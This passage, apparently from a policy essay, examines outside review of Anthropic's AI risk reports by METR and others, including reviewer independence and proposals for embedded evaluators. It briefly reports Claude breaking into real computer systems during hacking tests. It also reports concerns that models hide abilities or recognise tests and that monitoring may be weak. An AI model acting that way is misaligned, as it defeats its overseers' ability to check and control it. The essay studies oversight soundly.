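Keeping the correction secret would make it harder to offset but would also stop outsiders from checking it. Publishing the method in advance and changing the correction only at fixed dates seems better, provided someone else checks the numbers used to calculate it.

### Anthropic's terms for outside reviewers

For now, most of that checking depends on what companies permit. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires an outside review when a risk report covers a model that Anthropic has found to be over the threshold for automated AI research, and when Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers couldn't judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review.

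Both conditions for a compulsory review depend on the company's own judgment. If its evaluators wrongly find that a model is below the research threshold, the company no longer has to let anyone check that finding. Anthropic has invited reviews that the policy didn't require, but a company could stop doing that when a review is most needed.

The rules for choosing reviewers cover some of the same problems as the Gujarat reform.

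| | Gujarat reform | Anthropic's policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who picks the reviewer | Chance | Anthropic, after consulting its board and with the trust's approval |
| Money | Fixed fee from a central fund | No financial interest in Anthropic; no reviewer that depends entirely on it and similar companies |
| Personal ties | Not part of the reform | No family, romantic or shared-home ties with staff |
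| Repeat measurements | Engineers recheck a random sample | None required |
| Result | Report to the regulator | Public review, requested within 30 days |

Reviewers receive the report with only the cuts that the law requires, and may publish criticism of Anthropic as long as they don't reveal its confidential information. They also judge whether the cuts in the public version are reasonable. But the policy allows the board and the trust to consider the report before the outside review is finished. In a separate yearly review, a third party checks whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

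### What METR's reviews found

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but it based this on later evidence, including its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a survey of 16 staff as a "no" and had overlooked the danger of a large acceleration before full automation.

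The next report, in August, covered models up to July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the claim that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' wishes. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or the training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

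That doubt about detection matters more than the agreement. Suppose that, before anyone reads the report, there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. If Anthropic's methods would report a low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low and 10% of the time when it's high, a report of low risk cuts that chance to under 3%. If they would instead report a low risk 60% of the time when it's high, the chance only falls to about 14%. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may have stronger covert abilities, and recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

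Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no cuts. Reviewers working this way can show that a conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence, but they can't show that a test failed to draw out a model's full ability, which is the error most likely to undermine an argument based on the model's limited abilities.

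METR had much better access for its next assessment, which examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's claim about how much AI was speeding up research. In the public report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two overall seemed plausible, although it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's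 leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic had earlier measured an uplift of 1.97 against a limit of 2 in its biology trial with Opus 4.5. Two such results on different quantities could easily be a coincidence, and Anthropic gave METR the figures that revealed the second one. But a public record of all assessments would let outsiders count how often results come this close to a limit.

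According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed from public view most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely. METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers would most want to see the evidence in such cases.

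### Whether companies act on outside findings

Outside review changes a decision only if the company responds. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence of such responses. Its researchers collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and found 211 results that pointed to a possible safety hazard in a named model or developer. Of these, 179 met their standard for significant risk, and companies had publicly documented no specific and proportionate response to 154 (86%) of the 179. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 but took binding action in only one case.

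The 86% figure probably overstates the share of findings that companies ignored. A response counted only if the company publicly described the fix and named the finding that prompted it. A company that quietly retrained a model, or reported a fix without crediting the evaluator, would count as having done nothing. The study does show that outsiders usually can't tell whether a finding led to anything. This is a serious gap if a trigger is supposed to be adjusted based on its past errors, because unrecorded responses can't inform the adjustment.

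Outside review can help even before the reviewer starts work. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and reported three cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. Without METR's request, Anthropic might not have found the fourth case.

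### Proposals for independent verification

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, comparing them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement in October, with METR. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that METR has six people on site and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out that Anthropic can still require them to remove some sensitive findings.

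Unlike the October reviewers, embedded evaluators could check how staff ran a test or ask for another run with better tools. An earlier pilot of outside assessment, reported in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covered the danger from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Using one reviewer for all four companies makes their results easier to compare, but any bias the reviewer has affects all four.

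Unlike bank supervisors, AI evaluators so far have no legal powers and depend on companies to invite them. In Britain, the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praised the AI Security Institute but criticised its reliance on voluntary cooperation, which doesn't guarantee early access to models or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The ten gaps it listed include no legal power to get access, no independent checks on safety claims, and no power to stop a release.

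California's SB 53 goes further. It lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose evidence, and gives public bodies a role in checking it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) supports this approach and notes that New York and Illinois have followed it. It also concludes that California needs a stronger supply of evaluators. The Belfer Center recommends formal duties to respond to findings, fix problems and let someone verify the fix, as in food, transport and finance.

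Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR, thinks talk of auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify, and that reviewers should mainly produce and publish new evidence. Other scientists can judge a reviewer's work only if the evidence is published along with the verdict. Publishing it also means a company gains less by choosing a friendly reviewer. This is a good way to hold reviewers accountable, but Anthropic's cuts in November show how much it depends on the company's consent.

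### Reviewers' own limits and biases

An outside reviewer may also be less accurate than the people under review. Company staff know how they trained a model, include more specialists and can run more tests. Six visitors can't examine everything at a company with thousands of employees. Reviews can also lag behind the models, and those covered by METR's November review were almost four months old when it was published. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that access matters, and so do evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests.

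Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people, no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw, and too little independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared building that hosts some of those employees. Gyges believes METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic if it were held to the rules for financial auditors.

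The ties are a weakness, and the Gujarat results suggest taking them seriously even when everyone is honest. Still, METR seems willing to criticize Anthropic publicly. It has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in two reviews, pointed out a miscounted answer, and disputed the public wording on acceleration. But METR has agreed with the final verdict of low risk every time, and if the risk was low, an accurate reviewer and a slightly deferential one would both have done so.

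Reviewers could also err towards alarm. People who choose to work on AI dangers may expect to find them, and an organisation whose importance grows with the perceived risk has an incentive to overstate that risk. Adopting the higher of two estimates could then just add false alarms.

The company and its reviewers could settle some of their disagreements by forecasting the same measurable events before either sees the other's numbers. Neither should choose the events. If one gives each event a 5% chance and the other 14%, about 64 independent results would usually show whose forecast was closer.
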